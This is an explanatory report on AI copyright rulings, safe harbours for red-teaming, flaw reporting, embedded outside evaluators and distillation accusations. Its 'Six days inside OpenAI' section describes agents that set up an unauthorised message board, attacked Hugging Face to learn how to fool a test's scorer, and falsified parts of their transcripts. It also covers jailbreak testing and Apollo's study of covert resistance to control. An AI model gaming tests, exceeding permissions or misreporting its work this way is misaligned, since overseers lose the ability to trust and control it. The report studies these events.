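The largest payment to authors came from evidence that a developer had downloaded pirated books, and no one had to extract that evidence from a model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded Books3, along with at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen and at least two million from another pirate library. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025) quotes his finding that the company knew the books were pirated. Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

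Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each before costs. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, so the company could have owed up to about $72 billion. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) notes that the settlement doesn't cover claims about Claude's output, so the authors still have a reason to test the model.

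Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the case brought by Kadrey and twelve other authors. He said they had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama would flood the market for their books, but warned that such copying would often be illegal. The authors had not shown in either case that a model could reproduce much of their work. The studies of extracted books provide the kind of evidence both judges found missing, at least for the few authors whose books a model has memorised.

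On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first ruling by an American appeals court on AI training. It held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on 2,243 case summaries from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the judges took into account harm to the developing market for licensing such summaries to train AI. Publishers who sell licences can therefore cite the harm that unpaid copying does to their market. But the court treated generative AI as a different case, because ROSS's tool only retrieved existing passages.

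Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, relies less on copyright. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for breaking its user agreement, alleging that Anthropic's crawler had returned more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped. Anthropic disputes the claims. In October, Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three scraping firms. It said it had planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Perplexity denies wrongdoing. Planting a post takes little effort and is a rather convincing test, because the prober knows exactly where the text could have come from.

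### Can a developer that scraped object to being copied?

Developers copied millions of books and articles without asking, and now complain when rivals collect their models' answers to train on. Critics consider this hypocritical, especially since some developers have also trained on competitors' outputs. Developers can answer that the two kinds of copying differ.

They can first argue that training on a book is fair use because it produces something very different from a book, while distillation produces a competing model. ROSS lost largely because it built a competitor. Its conduct also resembled covert distillation, because it got the summaries through a third party after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, as Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) recounts. But this reasoning also threatens developers whose products replace what they copied. Digiday's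 *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that in court filings unsealed in September 2026, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive, period" and an "existential threat" to publishers.

Copyright may also protect the developers less than the people whose work they copied. American copyright law requires a human author, so a developer may own no copyright in its model's answers. A rival that copies those answers might not need a fair use defence.

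Developers have a better legal argument than the sites they scraped, because their customers agree not to train competing models on the answers, whereas a company that scrapes a public page may have agreed to nothing. But the contract doesn't bind a rival that gets the answers from someone else's account. The moral difference is smaller, since a site that blocks GPTBot has refused as clearly as any contract could, and most people whose pages ended up in early training sets didn't know there was anything to refuse.

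Using false identities is harder to excuse. If copiers used fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic alleges, they deceived it in a way that a crawler announcing its name does not deceive a website. This complaint applies only to copiers who lie about who they are, and it would be more persuasive from a company that hadn't knowingly downloaded pirated books. Still, one company's misconduct doesn't excuse another's, and Anthropic has at least paid for some of its own.

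Developers also say that a copied model may have dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. A copied newspaper article poses no comparable risk. That risk is a good reason to protect, for example, a model's ability to find security flaws, but it has little to do with who owns the model's answers and wouldn't justify stopping a rival from copying its skill at translation.

The US government has cited national security both to defend training on news articles and to oppose the copying of American models. In early September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI against the Times, arguing partly that models trained on news articles help security officials, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The two positions are compatible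 if the aim is to keep American developers ahead, but that national interest doesn't explain to a newspaper why its work was free to take. Developers can consistently object to fraud and to the spread of dangerous skills. They have a much weaker case against a paying customer who openly trains a harmless model on their models' answers, unless they accept that publishers were also entitled to refuse them.

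## Independent researchers ask for the right to test, from 2024

The terms of service that forbid rivals to copy a model also forbid much of what safety researchers do. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist abuse or help someone build a weapon, researchers have to ask it to. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the image-generator company Midjourney, and found that all five prohibited such requests. The terms generally let a company close researchers' accounts without giving a reason, and researchers may need those accounts for all their other work.

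### Closed accounts and avoided subjects

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and the start-up Inflection, most often at Midjourney. They withhold most details to protect the people involved, but they do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company suspended his account repeatedly without warning. Such suspensions soon cost a user hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it harder to open a new account. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright at its expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

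Research that was never done is harder to count. Longpre's group reports, based on informal talks with colleagues, that researchers felt pressure to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, and to share findings only with close contacts. The group acknowledges that its sample is skewed, because everyone in it had decided to do the research despite the risk. More than 350 researchers and other professionals signed an open letter saying that fear of legal trouble was holding back independent testing, according to a letter to the US Copyright Office from the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024). The signatures are evidence that the worry was common, but they don't measure how much research it prevented.

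Two American laws cause most of the legal worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress passed both long before ChatGPT, so lawyers can argue about whether an unusual prompt breaks either. When OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT in February 2024, researchers saw how a company might describe testing it didn't like. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue. The policy also defines such research as work on security flaws, so it may not cover a study of whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice.

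### A promise in two halves

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules. The Knight Institute at Columbia University had long supported a similar promise for people who study social media.

Under the legal half, which covers lawsuits, the company would treat the research as authorised under the computer-fraud law, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any of its terms that forbid the test. In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across someone's personal data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies. The company couldn't be the only judge of whether she had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision for themselves,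 so they could withdraw their promise to researchers whenever a finding embarrassed them.

The technical half protects researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue is little help to someone whose account an automatic filter has closed. Longpre's group suggests two ways to do this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access that the company can trace to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could run an open appeals process and reinstate researchers it had banned by mistake.

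A criminal could claim to be a researcher too. The legal half deals with this fairly well, because protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a dangerous answer, or never reported it, wouldn't qualify. The promise also covers only civil claims, so prosecutors could still bring charges. Protecting accounts is harder, because a filter has to act within seconds, before anyone can know what the user will do with the answer. Approving researchers in advance solves that problem but favours people with connections, and an artist like Southen might have no university to vouch for him.

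A safe harbour would mainly change the risk for people who intend to publish. In the invented example of the academic and the rival firm, removing the academic's penalty would raise her expected gain from $6,000 to $16,000. The firm's figures would stay the same, because it wouldn't tell the developer what it had done.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre's group found its limits unclear. The other companies' promises covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, but not jailbreaks or harmful answers. A year later, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) still warned that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection could deter researchers. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have run bounty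 programmes that permit some jailbreaking, but the company chooses the subject, so a bounty for biological risks doesn't protect someone who wants to test for racial bias.

### The Copyright Office refuses an exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for a legal exemption. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201, and security researchers already had one. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for another to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the office on these requests, supported enabling the research.

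The office refused, finding too little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred anyone, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The researchers had already objected that the office hadn't demanded lawsuits or threatening letters as proof for related exemptions in earlier rounds. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, also reasoned that the harm came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from the law. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes another official, Suzy Wilson, who said the refusal wasn't a judgement on the research.

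The Center for Cybersecurity Policy nevertheless treated the decision as a partial win, because it read the office's reasoning as confirmation that common testing methods don't break Section 1201. If that reading is right, researchers lost little, because an exemption would have protected them from one kind of lawsuit but wouldn't have reopened closed accounts. Perlmutter's reasoning also supports the case for a safe harbour, since it attributes the problem to the companies' rules, which they can change. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security law, lists the next round of exemptions for October 2027.

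### How to report a flaw

Researchers who are allowed to test a model still have to find someone who will listen to their reports, and most of the organisations that Shen and colleagues told about jailbreaks were slow to reply. Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal by 34 authors for a standard way to submit such reports.

1. **Report.** The researcher fills in a form with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it violates. She also states how often the flaw appears.
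2. **Triage.** The people who receive the form use its labels to decide how urgent the flaw is and whether other systems are likely to share it.
3. **Notice to others.** A new Disclosure Coordination Center sends the report to everyone who may need to act, including other developers, the websites that host models and the makers of apps built on them.
4. **Publication.** The public sees the report after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre sets the length of the delay and considers requests to extend it.

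The rate matters because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose a prompt produces a dangerous answer in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5% of the time. An engineer who tries it 50 times has a 47% chance (0.985^50) of seeing nothing wrong, and might close the case. She would need about 200 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

A group that includes researchers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon has since built FLARE-AI, a website that turns a completed form into a report in a standard format and can send it to several organisations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the site as a demonstration and reports that its designers consulted Anthropic and Google. The site asks about child sexual abuse material first and directs anyone reporting it to the authorities, because even a well-meaning person may break the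 law by sending it.

Carnegie Mellon University compares FLARE-AI to the system its CERT Coordination Center runs for software flaws. Software companies and the people who attack their products took years to agree that flaws should be reported privately and published only after the company has had time to fix them. Carlini's group later followed this practice with OpenAI and Google.

The bargain works less well when a flaw lies in what a model has learned. A software company can usually correct a few lines of code and release a new version. Memorised text is much harder to remove from a model's weights, and nobody can send a correction to every copy of an open-weight model. The waiting period may therefore end before the flaw is fixed, as it did for some of the systems Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from.

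Many flaws also affect several companies at once. Ruth Appel, who co-wrote the proposal, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that models trained on similar data or built in similar ways can share a flaw. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, but if she tells thirty, the flaw is unlikely to stay secret. A coordination centre would help her choose whom to tell, but it would also hold a collection of unrepaired flaws that criminals and intelligence agencies would want.

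Finally, people disagree about what counts as a flaw. Almost everyone agrees that a stranger shouldn't be able to read your email, but people often dispute whether a model is politically biased, or whether an answer about repairing faulty code is dangerous. A centre can pass on such a complaint, but the developer may reasonably reply that the model is working as intended.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

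Some outsiders avoid these problems by making an agreement with the developer. METR and Apollo Research get access this way. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, and Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Government institutes have their own agreements.

These evaluators can see material that customers can't. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published one version of its review before taking account of Anthropic's planned changes and another afterward, so readers can see where its opinion changed (METR 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*,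 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought.

The developer usually has the right to remove confidential details before publication. METR therefore opens its reports by stating whether any removed information mattered to its conclusions. This lets METR warn readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is.

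Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before its release comes too late. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the paper argues that some of the most serious dangers arise in that period. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether anyone monitors everywhere the model runs, which an evaluator who has only the model can't check.

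### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them more records after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission.

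OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored it. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal the answers. Nobody could have established this from outside, because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from customers. Even the transcripts weren't wholly reliable, since agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those examined. The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

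OpenAI decided what the inquiry covered and excluded earlier incidents in training, a compromise of its own systems, and its investigation and planned repairs. It could also remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR says it noted in the report any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

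METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. The need to stay on good terms with developers probably put more pressure on it than money did. In a footnote, METR writes that its work relies on those relationships, and that it was aware a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It admits that this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its findings.

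The admission makes METR more believable on the facts, since an evaluator that wanted to hide the pressure would have left the footnote out. Such pressure is more likely to soften the wording than to change the reported number of agents. But readers can't tell which sentences METR softened, and a second team can't check its work without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI could also choose which incident to open to outsiders, and METR couldn't correct for that by being honest.

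According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need to let investigators run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most demanding version, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that his company would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to independent assessment.

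Anthropic was the first to announce results, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a METR team. The six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA also carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

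The promise ran into trouble at OpenAI within weeks. Around the start of October the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied sharing company secrets. OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff had found that some of them used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing what the messages contained. Either way, the firings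 may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups of assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The terms of the arrangements at the two companies differ considerably, as three of them show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
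| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantial talks with others | A handful of models and selected tests |
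| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions | Redactions; staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an employee would learn what colleagues are worried about. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat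 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

The rule on staff statements shows why access alone isn't enough. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm the claim and Apollo can't find a record, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an engineer may be mistaken, but the rule would also keep an accurate warning from the public.

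In all these cases the developer chooses who examines it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees, though Transluce describes this as a check on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no fee, and OpenAI pays for the computing. Goodfire is in a more awkward position, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may still do excellent work, but readers should know about the reported offer.

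Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. The public findings also don't always go to someone with power over the company. Transluce, however, will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access.

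METR's team at Anthropic had started work by mid-October. OpenAI had also tried the idea with METR and Redwood, who assessed its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings. The newer assessments at OpenAI will take longer. Transluce's six-week assessment ends around the middle of January 2027, and Apollo's four-month one will run further into the year.

Assessors who are refused can at most say so publicly, but a court can order a company to hand over its records, as one did with 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's August inquiry covered only the Hugging Face attack.

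## Rival developers train on each other's outputs, 2023 to 2026

A rival developer can train its own model on the answers any paying customer receives, provided it collects enough of them. It does not need the hidden reasoning and internal records that METR and Apollo Research had to negotiate for access to.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation adjusts the student's weights until the probabilities it gives each possible next token are close to the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "The train is" and only three words can follow.

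| Next word | Teacher's probability, p | Student's probability, q |
|---|---|---|
| late | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| early | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| full | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A copier who can see all of the teacher's probabilities can measure the difference directly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

The sum is over all possible next tokens. Here D is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.184. D would be zero if the two columns matched. Training lowers the average of D over many texts.

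Most commercial services now hide these probabilities, so the copier has only the words the teacher wrote. It then minimises

L = −Σ log q(next token)

The sum runs over the tokens in the teacher's answers, and q is the probability the student gave each token before seeing it. The student's loss is −log 0.4, or 0.916, if the teacher writes "late", and −log 0.2, or 1.609, if the teacher writes "full". Over many answers the teacher writes "late" 70% of the time, "early" 20% and "full" 10%, so the average loss is 0.986.

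That average is D (0.184) plus 0.802, the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which measures how unpredictable the teacher is. The student can't change the entropy, so it can lower its loss only by lowering D. Training on text alone therefore pushes the student toward the same target as training on full scores, but it takes many more queries. A copier can read the probability of "late", 0.7, from one set of scores, but would need 84 replies to estimate it from words alone with a standard error of five percentage points. In practice, copiers ask thousands of different questions rather than repeating one 84 times, and rely on the student to apply what it learns to new ones.

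A student model has much more to learn from if it can train on the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. In the example from OpenAI's guide, a student would train on 162 tokens with the visible answer alone and 1,186 with the reasoning included, which contains the steps that led to the answer.

A teacher model can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers to a problem, the teacher scores them against a marking scheme, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The student can improve this way without copying any of the teacher's text, which makes it harder to show where the improvement came from.

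### From Alpaca to reasoning models

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, one of the first well-known copies of a commercial chatbot's behaviour. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned Meta's small LLaMA 7B on them, for less than $600 in total. In the group's own small comparison, people preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's, which made it look as if anyone with a few hundred dollars could catch up.

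*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) showed why such comparisons were misleading. Imitation improved a model's style and its ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses, presumably because a confident, well-organised answer looks good whether or not it is right. The paper concludes that a company can protect its lead by training a powerful base model. It adds that if two groups have equally good base models, either can easily copy the other's behaviour without paying people to write examples.

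By 2025 several Chinese developers had strong base models of their own, so Alpaca's main weakness no longer applied to them. Copiers could also collect better training material from reasoning models, because a worked solution shows the student model how to solve a problem, which the early copies had done poorly. This explanation fits OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, in which student models generally learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries.

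Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from training on fewer exchanges than copiers have collected. The research also found that a student model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. The report gives no figures for these experiments, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were or how much they depended on the student's base model.

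### The accusations

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, the following month. Rumours that it had distilled American models began with V3 and grew after R1. OpenAI said it had seen evidence of distillation but declined to give Fortune (2025) any details. It repeated the accusation in a memo in February 2026.

That month Google and Anthropic also said others had tried to copy their models. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Anthropic gave much larger numbers and named three companies, then named more in September.

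| Published in 2026 | Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | What the company mainly sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer vision |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |
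| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, and answers to pass on to its own customers |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | The same |
| September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, hacking skills, help with cleaning training data |
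| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Training data based on its own users' conversations |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's total in February was about a ninetieth of MiniMax's, but in some of those exchanges DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is especially useful for training. The September figures also cover very different lengths of time, so the table doesn't show which company copied fastest.

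In June, between these two reports, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee about Alibaba. It alleged that operators linked to the company had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. That period overlaps with the one in September's report, so the two totals may count some of the same exchanges. Even if September's 151 million includes all 28.8 million, at least 122 million were not in June's count. At Alibaba's reported peak of nearly three million a day, those would take at least 40 days. Either the campaign grew rapidly after the letter, or Anthropic recognised older traffic that it had missed in June.

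Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and used the exchanges to build training data. The customers thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model. The forwarding also exposed their data to Anthropic. One user, who Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, uploaded camera footage of a person he was tracking. Another sent working passwords for a Russian government database.

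Some companies may not need to query Claude because they can buy transcripts of its conversations, which leaves them with no account for Anthropic to ban. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that recorded their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly runs such a service through a shell company that sells access only to American models.

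On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the firms have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of the firms' strategy. They also say MiniMax tried to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

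OpenAI has since made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to original changes in the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. When the White House accused Chinese companies in general in April, the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

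### Why developers have to pool accounts

Thousands of near-identical requests for careful data analysis from hundreds of accounts are suspicious, but a developer that examines each account separately may miss the pattern because a single such request is ordinary. Anthropic's figures show that some copiers spread their requests thinly across accounts.

| Accused company | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
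|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds around the clock. This looks odd for a person, though a busy programming agent could easily do it. An account that sends six requests a day looks like an occasional user, and a limit low enough to stop it would also stop most honest customers.

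Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a way to examine requests in batches. Their program turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can calculate how similar any two requests are. It then compares a batch of 1,500 new requests with batches of normal traffic:

score = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the normal batch − 2 × average similarity between them

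If both batches are normal, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. If instead a copier's requests resemble one another (0.8) more than normal requests do (0.5), and the similarity between the two batches is only 0.4, the score is 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. The program raises an alarm when the score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparisons between two normal batches, so setting this limit requires no examples of copying.

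In tests with 14 combinations of copying and normal requests, the program flagged every batch that came entirely from a copier and only 0.3% of the normal ones. It flagged 93.7% of batches in which copying made up 10% of the requests, and 59.0% when the share was 5%.

A low error rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 150 million requests a day, grouped into 100,000 batches, and 200 of those batches contain 10% copying. The program would catch about 187 of the 200 but would also flag about 300 batches with no copying, so roughly three in five alarms would be false. That is accurate enough to decide what staff should investigate, but not to ban customers automatically.

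Moonshot's forwarded requests, about 30,000 a day, would make up 0.02% of the traffic in the same imaginary service, far below the 5% at which the program already missed two batches in five. The developer would first have to group accounts that seem to belong together. Even that might not be enough, because the forwarded requests were ordinary questions from real customers, while Liu and colleagues tested copying methods from academic research, which drew their requests from sources such as Wikipedia text and medical questions.

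Account data is therefore at least as important as the content of requests. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The American agencies tell developers to watch for accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all together. When it banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the other.

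### What the agencies advise

Besides stricter identity checks, the agencies recommend making answers less useful to suspected copiers. A developer can shorten the reasoning, reach a correct answer by a different route, vary the style, or switch customers to a weaker model without telling them. It can also add random noise to outputs using a method called differential privacy, but strong noise makes the answers worse for everyone.

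The agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This would protect METR when it works with Anthropic, because the company knows who its evaluators are, but it would not protect a researcher who tests from an ordinary account. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that, now that the advice is public, honest heavy users may also wonder whether they are getting the model they pay for.

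The developers that copy the most may also be the best at noticing countermeasures. According to the advisory, Chinese developers have their own systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. A company that receives millions of answers can compare them across accounts and discard the poor ones, which an academic with a few hundred answers can't do.

The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they know, because a campaign may be visible only when they combine their records. For example, Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 because of the model's safeguards, then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model. But the agencies haven't specified who should organise the sharing, or what legal protection companies would have when they exchange information about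 customers.

### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside the accusing companies can examine the account records behind most of these claims. Anthropic says it attributes each campaign with high confidence, and that some of its request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In the September report, it lists web domains and a network address for a network of fake dating apps, which gives other people something to check, but it lists nothing similar for the distillation campaigns.

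Anthropic also benefits if its accusations are believed, because it competes with the accused companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation made Chinese progress look more independent than it was, and so strengthened the case for export controls. Its June letter called the copying a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", according to Lawfare. These interests don't make the accusations false, and Anthropic also has something to lose if it is wrong, because it named seven companies in public.

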